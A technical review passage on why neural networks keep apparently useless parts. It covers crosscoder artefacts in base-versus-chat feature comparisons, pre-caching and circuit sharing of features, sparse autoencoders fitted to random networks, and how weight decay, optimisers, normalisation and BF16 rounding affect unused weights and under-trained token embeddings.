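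### Artefacts in the counts

Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty makes many features look specific to the chat model when the base model has them too. One cause, which they call complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and a simplified crosscoder chooses each length d to minimise

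(strength − d)² + 0.8d

The best length is 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, where the penalty for any added length outweighs the gain in accuracy. The measured Δ is therefore 1, which puts the feature in the chat-only group, although the true strengths give a Δ of 0.85.

The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. Suppose a concept has an activation of 1 and needs a vector of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature incurs an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature incur 1 each, for the same total, so the L1 penalty does not favor the shared feature. BatchTopK does, because it limits how many features can be active, and two separate features count more toward that limit than one shared feature.

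To check individual features, Minder and colleagues took each one's chat vector and calculated how much of it, when scaled up or down, best fitted the activations of each model:

ν = (best scale for the base model) / (best scale for the chat model)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. With a cut-off of 0.6, 67 per cent of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features (2,132 of 3,176) were wrongly classified, compared with only 1 of the 134 from BatchTopK. In two Llama models, the L1 figures were 50 and 58 per cent.

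The errors were worse for narrower fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues compared a medical model with the chat model it came from, and a reasoning model with its own predecessor. The L1 crosscoders yielded 246 and 59 apparently new features, of which 235 and 58 were false. The BatchTopK crosscoders yielded none, which suggests that the narrower fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing features. Medical training did change some features, since the scaling test still identified 13 that were much weaker in the original model.

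### What a shared feature shows

The two artefacts make fine-tuning appear to create more features than it does. Latent decoupling probably also makes it appear to destroy more than it does, because each false chat-only feature it produces has at least one counterpart on the base side. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only features and did not check the base-only ones in the same way. Still, the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 5 base-only features, so outright loss seems rare in the layer they studied.

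A feature can survive fine-tuning and still change. The base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 61 per cent of the shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 90 per cent of those in the L1 crosscoder. A crosscoder gives each feature the same activation in both models by design, so it cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

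The crosscoders also failed to reconstruct part of the activations. Over whole responses, this part accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models as the reconstructed part did. It could include features that fine-tuning removed or silenced.

Most features shared by the base and chat models are not vestiges. A chat model still needs grammar, vocabulary and facts about the world, so many of the shared features must be in use. Others may be suppressed or may no longer matter, but the feature vectors look the same in all three cases. Ablating each shared feature in both models could separate these cases. A feature would be a good candidate for a vestige if removing it raises the base model's loss on web text but leaves the chat model's fine-tuning loss unchanged. This test would need a large and varied set of conversations.

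### Biases from pretraining

Persistent biases are further evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of a model in place. Biderman and colleagues cite two 2025 studies. Ghate and colleagues found signs that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning, and Mickel and colleagues found that biases in models' internal representations persist despite extensive efforts to counter them.

A bias that still shows in a model's answers is in use, even if it is unwanted. It may lower the fine-tuning loss if the fine-tuning data contain the same associations as the pretraining data. A bias that shows only in the activations could be in use, suppressed or idle, and probing cannot distinguish these cases.

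Developers sometimes leave a bias in the weights and compensate for it elsewhere. Biderman and colleagues describe how DALL-E 2, an image generator, produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the association the model had learned. The association was not vestigial, because the extra words were needed to counteract it.

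### Vestigial reasoning

Something similar may happen in a model's written reasoning. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) uses the term "vestigial reasoning" for steps that reinforcement learning leaves behind although they no longer help. In an experiment from *Do models say what they learn?*, a model with 7 billion weights learned to approve or reject loan applications by hidden rules, such as approving all Canadians, but rarely mentioned the deciding fact in its reasoning. It followed the rule 99.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, and 73.6 per cent when forced to answer at once, or 81.3 per cent with a prompt that asked only for a decision. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, but it is large enough that the reasoning may still have contributed something. Some of the text may never have helped, because reinforcement learning strengthens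 whatever a model wrote before a rewarded answer, including text that did not contribute to it. A commenter on the post objected that a length penalty, which would act on unneeded words much as weight decay acts on unneeded weights, would probably remove most of the useless text, and Biddulph agreed.

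## Features computed where the model does not need them

A language model computes some features at positions where they don't help predict the next token, even when its task has never changed. Someone who examined only those positions might mistake these features for the leftovers that fine-tuning can produce when it gives a model a new task. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace how training produces these features. They call a feature useless for a prediction if some optimal predictor of that token would not compute it.

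### Three routes for the training signal

A feature here is a direction in the residual stream at one layer and one position. In direct learning, the training signal comes from the next prediction, which the feature improves.

In pre-caching, the signal comes from a later prediction, because attention heads at later positions read the feature. In the "Vera Novak" example, the previous-token head stores information at "Novak" that does not help predict "met", but that the induction head uses at the second "Vera".

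In circuit sharing, a feature that is useful at some positions also appears at others because the model applies the same weights at every position.

To separate these routes for a feature at position i, Rofin and colleagues compute two gradients for the loss at each position j. Gⱼ is the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights. Sⱼ is the gradient when the stream at position i and the chosen layer counts as a constant, so that no signal passes back through it. The three parts are

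direct = Gᵢ − Sᵢ

pre-cached = Σ (Gⱼ − Sⱼ), summed over every position j except i

shared = Σ Sⱼ, summed over every position j

The parts add up to the full gradient, Σ Gⱼ, because the S terms cancel. Positions before i add nothing to the pre-cached part, since their predictions cannot depend on position i. The shared part is the remainder, including every signal that bypasses the chosen point.

For example, suppose one weight w produces a feature at two positions by multiplying inputs of 1 and 2. The prediction at position 1 ignores the feature. The prediction at position 2 uses it from both positions, and its loss has a slope of −0.3 with respect to the feature at position 1 and −0.5 with respect to the feature at position 2. For the feature at position 1, the direct part of the gradient is 0, the pre-cached part is −0.3 × 1 = −0.3, and the shared part is −0.5 × 2 = −1. With a learning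 rate of 0.1, w rises by 0.13, so the feature at position 1 grows even though the loss at that position contributes nothing to the update.

To find out how much each route contributed to a real feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit a probe for the feature, and then repeat the training run exactly. At every step they compute

mismatch = ½ · (feature's value now − its value in the finished model)²

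A route's influence is the rate at which its part of the update reduces this mismatch. If its influence summed over all steps is positive, the route helped build the feature.

### Blocking the routes in toy tasks

Rofin and colleagues first trained two-layer transformers on 20-token sequences with a three-token vocabulary. The first ten tokens were random. In the Majority task, the last ten came from the tokens that were most common in the first ten. In Conditioned Majority, they came from the tokens that had most often followed the token A. During the random half, tracking the most common token so far or detecting that the previous token was A does not help a model predict the next token.

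They blocked pre-caching with myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) that stops the gradient of each prediction's loss from reaching activations at earlier positions. They blocked circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. The table gives accuracy on the first token of the second half.

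| Route blocked | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Circuit sharing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Probes read the two features from the random half least reliably when both routes were blocked, and restoring either route made the probes more reliable. Conditioned Majority requires pre-caching because its solution takes two steps, like an induction head's, and the first step is never useful at the position where it is computed.

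In Majority, the signal for the feature came mostly through sharing during the random half. The direct route became the main one at the tenth token, where the model first needs the feature. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching clearly built the feature in the model with separate weights, but no route stood out in the ordinary model, which Rofin and colleagues suspect learned a shortcut.

A model may rarely use a pre-cached feature. Wu and colleagues trained a model on a stream of random numbers x. It usually had only to repeat the current number, but with probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. When p is 0.01, about 90 per cent of the sines are never needed (0.99¹⁰), yet an ordinary model computed the sine of each number as it arrived. Its loss, divided by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic model and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. These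 sines could easily seem unnecessary in a short test sample, which might include few or no cases that use them.

### Squares on an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs. Researchers train transformers on lists of moves, which never show the board, and then check whether the models represent it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tests seven language models and concludes that they represent the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this. Models adapted to small data sets labelled by board state generalised according to which moves were legal next, rather than the whole board.

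Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. They call an occupied square useful at a given move if flipping its disc would change which moves are legal. In their six-layer transformer, probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the influence of each route.

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
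|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct influence is indistinguishable from zero for useless squares, which explains why the model represents them less well. It still represents them because sharing and pre-caching supply a signal. By the midpoints of the intervals, sharing provides 6.4 of the total 7.2, so the representation of a useless square is mostly a by-product at that move. The smaller pre-cached influence also makes sense because a disc that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal several turns later.

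These figures come from a single training run and cover 16 central squares and every fourth move. The intervals therefore don't include variation between runs. Rofin and colleagues also describe the results for individual squares as noisy.

### Pre-caching in language models

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on simple children's stories to test whether pre-caching matters for ordinary text. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the myopic models typically gave the right token less than half the probability that the normally trained models did.

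Wu and colleagues had found a much smaller gap. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on web text, and its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier positions therefore came from features that also helped at the positions where the model computed them, which they call breadcrumbs. They also found that pre-caching became more important as models grew, which makes it odd that myopic training hurt the tiny story models so much more than GPT-2.

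The two versions of myopic training may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues let each prediction train the weights that turn earlier positions into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the gradient after the keys and values are computed, so those weights would learn only from each position's attention to itself. If so, Rofin and colleagues' myopic models also had trouble learning to use information from earlier positions, and the gap of 0.76 overstates the value of pre-caching.

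Grammatical features did not depend on pre-caching. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in normal and myopic models, and direct learning contributed more to these features than pre-caching did in all four layers. The exception was a feature for how far through the original story a token came. Pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did in the second and third layers.

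Preparing for later positions may also make the current prediction slightly worse. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, gave a transformer two computation steps per token, one to store information for later positions and one to make the prediction. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control with the extra step but without separate jobs for the two steps reached 2.410, so only 0.020 of the improvement comes from the separation. Still, this suggests that the two jobs compete slightly in an ordinary transformer, and that training keeps pre-cached features because they help later predictions more than they harm the current one.

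Retraining a large model to trace its features would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used ablation on Gemma 2 2B. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, which is a dictionary like the crosscoder's but fitted to a single model. At a token where a feature was highly active, they set it to zero and compared the model's predictions with the originals:

Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

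Near the finished model, Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. Q ranged from 0.002, for a feature that responds to HTML and CSS code, to 13,710.8, for one that responds to class and method definitions. An experimenter who checked only the effects on next-token predictions would conclude that the second feature did nothing.

Before this analysis, Rofin and colleagues discarded 1,819 of the 16,384 features because removing them had little effect on any prediction in the passage. A search for vestiges should start with these. Some may still affect predictions more than ten tokens later, beyond the passages tested. Removing others may have had little effect because other components compensated.

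### Used elsewhere, or a by-product

Removing a feature at one position and then at every position would help to tell these cases apart.

| Feature at a given position | Removed there only | Removed everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Used for the next prediction | Next prediction worsens | Loss rises |
| Pre-cached | Later predictions worsen | Loss rises |
| Present only through sharing | No effect | Loss rises |
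| Vestigial throughout the model | No effect | No effect |

A pre-cached feature is used elsewhere in the text. A feature that is present only because positions share weights is a by-product at that position, such as a feature needed at the end of a sentence that the network also computes in the middle. The weights that produce it are still needed at other positions.

The routes describe how a feature arose, which may differ from how the model uses it now. A by-product that appears at a position only through sharing would gain a function if attention heads began to read it there. A pre-cached feature would become vestigial if later heads stopped reading it and nothing else used it.

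The influence measure would not reveal such a change. It is proportional to the difference between a feature's current value and its final value, so it shrinks near the end of training for every feature, whether or not the model still uses it.

### Features in untrained networks

Some apparent features do not come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to versions of these models with random weights. One version was the checkpoint from before training. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the token embeddings and the output matrix.

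The features were scored with a standard automatic test. A large language model is given passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It is then given passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a true example above a false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

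The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more clearly in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, and its features scored close to 0.5.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. In a random network with fixed embeddings, each word still enters as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers do not erase the differences between words. Suppose that the input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Σ zⱼdⱼ. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

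Wx = Σ zⱼ(Wdⱼ)

The directions have changed, but the same few coefficients zⱼ are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear layers, but in toy experiments the outputs of a random MLP were still sparse in this sense.

One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model was active on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning. The automatic description mentions people who train others, but the examples include training equipment and a brand of sports shoes.

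Heap and colleagues found that a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activity across different tokens, distinguished the trained models from the random ones. This entropy is 0 bits for a feature active on only one token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. It rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, whose features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders can find learned features in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof that they have done so.

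The autoencoder's dictionary can also be a source of error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to random. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. A dictionary direction may therefore have a clear description, and even affect the output, without matching a feature that the model uses as a unit. If removing a direction has no effect, the reason may be that the dictionary describes the model badly rather than that part of the model is unused.

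A feature may not be a remnant even if it has a clear description and ablating it does no harm. A feature tied to a single word could meet both conditions without ever having lowered the loss. The same may be true of some features that crosscoders find in both base and chat models.

Fitting a dictionary to the checkpoint from before training would show whether a similar feature was already present. Finding one would not rule out a vestige, since later layers might have used an accidental feature for a time and then stopped. Ablating the feature at an intermediate checkpoint could settle this if the loss were measured at later positions as well as on the next token.

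## Why training leaves useless parts in place

Features can persist at positions that don't use them because the same weights are useful at other positions. But if a part is useless everywhere and training uses weight decay, its weights shrink at every step and the part should eventually disappear. Whether it does in practice depends on how long training lasts, which parameters the optimiser decays, and how optimisers and number formats handle very small changes.

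### When training has settled

With plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as a penalty on squared weights, so training minimises

total = L + (λ/2) · Σw²

At a minimum, the slope of this total with respect to every weight is zero, which gives

∂L/∂w = −λw

With weight decay of strength λ, a weight settles where the slope of the training loss with respect to that weight equals −λ times the weight. If the loss does not depend on the weight, the slope is zero, so the weight must be zero too. If λ is 0.1 and the weight settles at 0.5, the slope must be −0.05, so raising the weight by 0.01 would lower the training loss by about 0.0005.

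The same reasoning applies to a whole component. Multiply all its weights by a number c. At c = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to c is

dL/dc = Σ w · ∂L/∂w = −λ · Σw²

Slightly strengthening a settled component lowers the training loss unless all its weights are zero. An experimenter could test this by scaling up a suspected vestige by 1 per cent and measuring the loss on the training data. If the loss did not fall, training had not settled. AdamW rescales each gradient, which would change the size of the drop, but the loss should still fall. This applies only to small changes, so removing the whole component would not necessarily raise the loss.

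Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves a related result for networks trained with squared error, very small steps and very weak decay. Once such a network fits its training data perfectly, the loss keeps it close to the set of perfect solutions but does not move it along that set. Weight decay alone does that, and it takes the network towards smaller weights by the most direct route. (Musat's penalty is λΣw² without the half, so the equilibrium slope is −2λw.)

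Musat illustrates this with a model that has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and its weights start at −1 and 1. They quickly reach about 0 and 2, which fits the example, and then drift slowly to about 1 and 1, the weights for correct addition. The training loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so the difference w₁ − w₂ gets no gradient. The difference is still −2 when the loss reaches zero, and only weight decay brings it to 0.

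A head that adds 3 and a later component that subtracts 3 cancel each other. If each effect is proportional to a single set of weights, the loss depends only on the sum of the two effects, and weight decay can shrink both together as fast as it shrinks an unused weight.

A useless part that persists under weight decay therefore needs an explanation. Training may have stopped before decay finished, or the optimiser may not decay those parameters. For example, *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) describes small language models trained with a decay of 0.1 on all weight matrices and none on biases or the scale factors in normalisation layers. The part may also still lower the training loss, even if it does not lower the test loss, or its weights may be useful on other inputs or at other positions. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case.

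| Part | Why it probably persists |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity in ResNet-50's middle layers | The selective channels also do other work |
| Output outside the key frequencies after grokking | The rule circuit produces it, or it helps slightly on the training examples |
| First-layer heads after in-context learning fades | The heads have a new function |
| Dead neurons | They get no gradient, and the architecture fixes the number of neurons |
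| Removable heads and deep layers | They still lower the training loss a little |
| Pretraining features after fine-tuning | They are still in use, or fine-tuning is too short for decay to matter |
| Features at positions that don't use them | Other positions need the same weights |

### How long decay takes

A weight with no loss gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. After t steps its value is

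w(t) = w(0) · (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ w(0) · e^(−ηλt)

It therefore takes 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7). This is the decay time in the table, which assumes a constant learning rate. The language-model rows use typical settings rather than those of a particular model.

| Set-up | η | λ | Decay time (steps) | Length of training (steps) | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
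| Modular addition | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 450,000 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Pretraining, short run | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 33,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Pretraining, long run | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 33,000 | 1,000,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.5% |

For ResNet-50, 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps, but Ranadive and colleagues trained with a momentum of 0.9. At each step, the optimiser keeps 0.9 of its previous update direction and adds the new gradient, including the decay term. A steady term therefore builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its size, which cuts the decay time to 10,000 steps, or about two epochs.

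Like the modular-addition run, the ResNet-50 run was long enough to remove any unused weight, even if the learning rate fell during training. If the rate dropped tenfold at epochs 30 and 60, a common schedule, a weight that lost its function at epoch 5 would shrink to less than a millionth of its size by the end. The class selectivity that remains at epoch 90 is therefore unlikely to be in weights that the network had stopped using. Gradients must still maintain the selective channels, presumably because those channels also do something else.

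The selectivity index would not show a partial decline in a channel's responses, though, because it is a ratio. If all the responses shrank to a hundredth of their size, the index would stay almost the same. Recording the size of each channel's output alongside its index would show whether the most selective channels had become weak.

Language-model pretraining is less clear-cut, because the number of steps varies so much and the learning rate usually falls. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero, and a part loses its function halfway through. Each of its weights would keep 69 per cent of its size in the short training run and 2.4 per cent in the long one. An MLP neuron's signal passes through two sets of shrinking weights, so its contribution to the output would fall further, to 47 per cent in the short run and about 0.06 per cent in the long one. Vestiges should therefore be easiest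 to find in models with short training runs, and among parts that lost their function late.

Fine-tuning leaves nearly everything in place, because shrinking an unused weight to a tenth of its size would take 2.3 million steps at these settings. That a pretraining feature survives is therefore no evidence that the fine-tuned model uses it. Only features that the new training signal actively suppresses are likely to disappear.

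### Normalisation

The calculation assumes that a smaller weight has a smaller effect, but a normalisation layer can cancel the change. If the network's output stays the same when all the weights in some group are multiplied by c, the slope of the loss with respect to c is zero:

Σ w · ∂L/∂w = 0

At equilibrium, this sum must equal −λΣw², which is possible only if all the weights are zero. In practice, the weights do not reach zero. The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step makes the vector slightly longer. A perpendicular step of 0.1, for example, takes a vector of length 1 to a length of about 1.005. The gradient also grows as the weights shrink, so this lengthening eventually offsets the shrinkage from weight decay. The weights' final size therefore depends on this balance rather than on how useful they are.

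Whether normalisation protects a useless part from weight decay depends on what the layer normalises. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, rescales each channel separately. If all the weights feeding a channel shrink to a hundredth of their size, the channel's normalised output stays the same. Decay can then weaken the channel only by shrinking its learned scale factor, if the optimiser decays that, and the next layer's weights on that channel. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream as a whole, so a neuron with shrunken weights contributes a smaller share of the total and is not protected. The modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues had no normalisation layers, so the decay-time calculation is most reliable for them.

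Token embeddings get some protection, since the embedding is the only thing in the stream when the first layer normalises it. Many models use RMSNorm, which computes

output = h / √(mean of h² + ε)

and then applies learned scale factors. Here h is the list of numbers at one position, and ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁶. An embedding with 4,096 entries and a length of 1 has a typical entry of about 0.016, which RMSNorm enlarges to about 1. If decay shrank the embedding to a sixteenth of its length, the typical output would still be 0.7. That much shrinkage takes about 92,000 steps at the pretraining settings above. Only when the entries are well below √ε, or 0.001, does the output fall in proportion.

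Shrunken embeddings also enlarge the gradients in a network's early layers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 language model, explains that the gradient passing back through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the length of the layer's input, so halving the embeddings doubles the gradient that reaches them. The OLMo developers had applied weight decay to every parameter, multiplying it by 1 − 0.1η at each step, where η is the learning rate. This made the embeddings so small that gradients in the early layers kept growing. The developers then exempted embeddings from decay, which stabilised their size but also means that nothing now removes unused ones.

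### The optimiser

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's update by the square root of that average. Decay works very differently depending on whether it comes before or after this division. AdamW applies decay separately, so an unused weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ as calculated above. The older method adds the L2 penalty's gradient, λw, to the loss gradient before the division. For a weight with no loss gradient, λw is then the whole gradient, and the update is approximately

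η · λw / √((λw)²) = η · (sign of w)

The λ cancels, so the weight moves towards zero by a fixed amount η at every step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 reaches zero in about 67 steps, whereas under AdamW it would still be 0.007 after 33,000 steps. If the weight recently had large gradients, the running average takes a few thousand steps to decay, but the weight still reaches zero far sooner than under AdamW. For weights with large loss gradients, the penalty is negligible because it is divided by a large number. A model trained using Adam with an L2 penalty should therefore contain almost no unused weights of noticeable size.

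Rescaling also affects weights whose gradients average zero but vary from batch to batch. Adam enlarges small gradients, so such a weight moves by roughly η per step in a random direction, however weak the gradient, provided it is well above the small constant that prevents division by zero. Under AdamW, these random steps and the decay balance when the weight's typical size is

√(η / 2λ)

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.039. Most weights in the model examined in *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on distributed reinforcement learning, are between 0.001 and 0.1, so noise alone can keep a useless weight at an ordinary size. The weight's old value still fades over one decay time. After several decay times only noise remains, which would not count as a vestige. Correlating the weights with those at an earlier checkpoint would distinguish noise from a vestige.

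### Rounding

Computers store numbers to a limited precision. BF16, a format common in training, keeps only eight binary digits of precision. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight disappears when the computer rounds the result, according to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*.

If a program stored weights only in BF16 and always rounded to the nearest value, weight decay would do nothing in any of the AdamW set-ups above. Even in the modular-addition networks, decay removes only 0.1 per cent of a weight per step, and rounding would restore the old value each time. Most training avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights in FP32, a format with 24 binary digits, and converting it to BF16 for each calculation. Small changes then accumulate in the FP32 copy. At the pretraining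 settings, an unused weight's BF16 value changes after up to about 130 steps of decay.

Rounding matters more when the learning rate is very low. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) drew attention to this setting by reporting that reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged even when it can update all of them. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of weights before and after training on publicly released models, using a test designed for BF16. Between 36 and 92 per cent of weights had the same stored value after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

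A weight can have a non-zero gradient and still keep its value, because the update may be too small to change the weight in BF16. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 per cent kept the same BF16 value. The learning rate was 0.000003, and a typical Adam update is about that size. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its BF16 value changes, which takes about 13 such updates in the same direction. *AuroraRL* similarly reports that only 1.27 per cent of updates were visible after conversion to BF16.

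Zhu and colleagues argue that precision is only part of the explanation, because the training software accumulated updates in FP32. They think reinforcement learning also concentrates its changes in particular weights. In five models trained from the same starting point on different data, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 per cent in the layer they examined, against 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. However, rounding alone would produce some extra overlap. The five models began with the same weights, and a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes, so the same large weights would tend to stay unchanged in every run. Zhu and colleagues themselves found that raising the learning rate made most of the unchanged weights change.

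Under either explanation, a weight that stays the same throughout reinforcement learning may be essential, unused or anything in between. At this learning rate, even a weight decay of 0.1 would need up to 13,000 steps to change an unused weight's BF16 value, and Miahi and Belilovsky's runs lasted 400 steps.

### Tokens that the model never saw

Under-trained tokens show what happens to parameters that get little or no gradient. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before training, often from different text, so some tokens hardly ever appear in the training data. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary.

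Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for under-trained tokens in a wide range of open models. They picked out tokens with suspicious embeddings, then tested each one with repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to produce an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

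The number of under-trained tokens depends more on the training data than on the vocabulary itself. Pythia and OLMo use essentially the same vocabulary, which its developers built from Pythia's training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in a Pythia model and 178 in an OLMo model, out of 993 candidates in each.

A language model uses each token in two ways. The input embedding represents the token when it appears in the text, and the output embedding helps to compute its probability as the next token. The input embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears, while the output embedding gets one at every step because training lowers the probability of every wrong token. Some models store the two embeddings separately, and others use a single "tied" embedding for both. If a token never appears in training, what happens to its embeddings depends on the gradient they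 get and on weight decay.

| Embedding of an unseen token | Gradient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Input, with decay | None | Shrinks towards zero |
| Input, without decay | None | Stays at its starting value |
| Output | Every step | Keeps an ordinary size |
| Tied | Every step | Keeps an ordinary size |

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched 291 publicly available model repositories for input embeddings with a length below one millionth, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found such embeddings in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output embeddings and in none of the 101 with tied ones. In a sample of 979 of these tokens, 92 per cent had an output embedding of at least 0.3 times the median length. Training can therefore maintain a token's output embedding while its input embedding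 vanishes.

One of the models, OLMoE, allows a precise test of the decay formula. Its peak learning rate was 0.0004 and its weight decay was 0.1, and the sum of ηλ over the whole run was between 26 and 27. The model has 251 near-zero input embeddings, and none of their tokens appeared in a 364-million-token sample of its training data. All but one of these embeddings had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to an exponent of about −26.3, so the formula held over more than eleven orders of magnitude.

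The remaining embedding had a length of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. It may belong to a token that appeared a few times partway through training and then never again, which would make it the only one of the 251 that could ever have been useful.

Embeddings that receive no gradient do not always shrink to zero. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the padding rows that developers add to round an embedding table up to a convenient size. No text can use these rows. In Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, their median length was 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. Weight decay may have shrunk them somewhat, but far less than in OLMoE. In all four models Zhang and colleagues studied, the embeddings of the 13 byte values that never occur in valid text were also still in their untrained state.

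Training maintains a token's embedding even when the token is very rare. Some byte tokens appear only when a model has to spell out a rare character. In Zhang and colleagues' estimate of Qwen3.8's training data, the typical one makes up about one in 50,000 tokens, yet the embeddings of these bytes were about as long as those of frequent tokens. By analogy, training may also maintain a neuron or head that matters only on rare inputs, so a component that rarely activates but has weights of ordinary size is more likely to be dormant than vestigial.

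A part is vestigial only if it once helped the model, which rules out padding rows and the embeddings of tokens that never appear in training. A closer test of whether vestigial parts persist would take tokens that were common in the first half of training, remove them from the second half, and track their embeddings. The weight decay formula predicts the norm of each embedding at the end of training.

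### Reading a neuron's age from its weights

The OLMoE result suggests a way to estimate when a dead ReLU neuron stopped firing. Because a dead neuron gets no gradient, its weights should shrink at a known rate under AdamW from the moment it dies. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, weights a hundredth the size of those in live neurons would mean the neuron died about 150,000 steps before the end of training.

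This would distinguish neurons that died at the start from those that fired for much of the run, without any saved checkpoints. It would not show whether a neuron ever lowered the loss. It would also fail if the neuron had occasionally fired again, or if its weights were unusually large or small when it died. Wild and Anderson's model would be a good one to test this on, because the time of death is known for thousands of its neurons.

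### When an unused part gets in the way later

Unused parameters can slow learning if training resumes on different data. *To See the Unseen* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on a reasoning task, using various tokens as arbitrary symbols. Accuracy reached 90 per cent in about 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, but took about 5,000 steps when they were tokens deliberately left unused in Gemma 3. The embeddings of the unused tokens are unusually similar, which may make them hard to tell apart. Land and Bartolo attribute such similarity to training, which pushes the output embeddings of all unseen tokens in the same direction.

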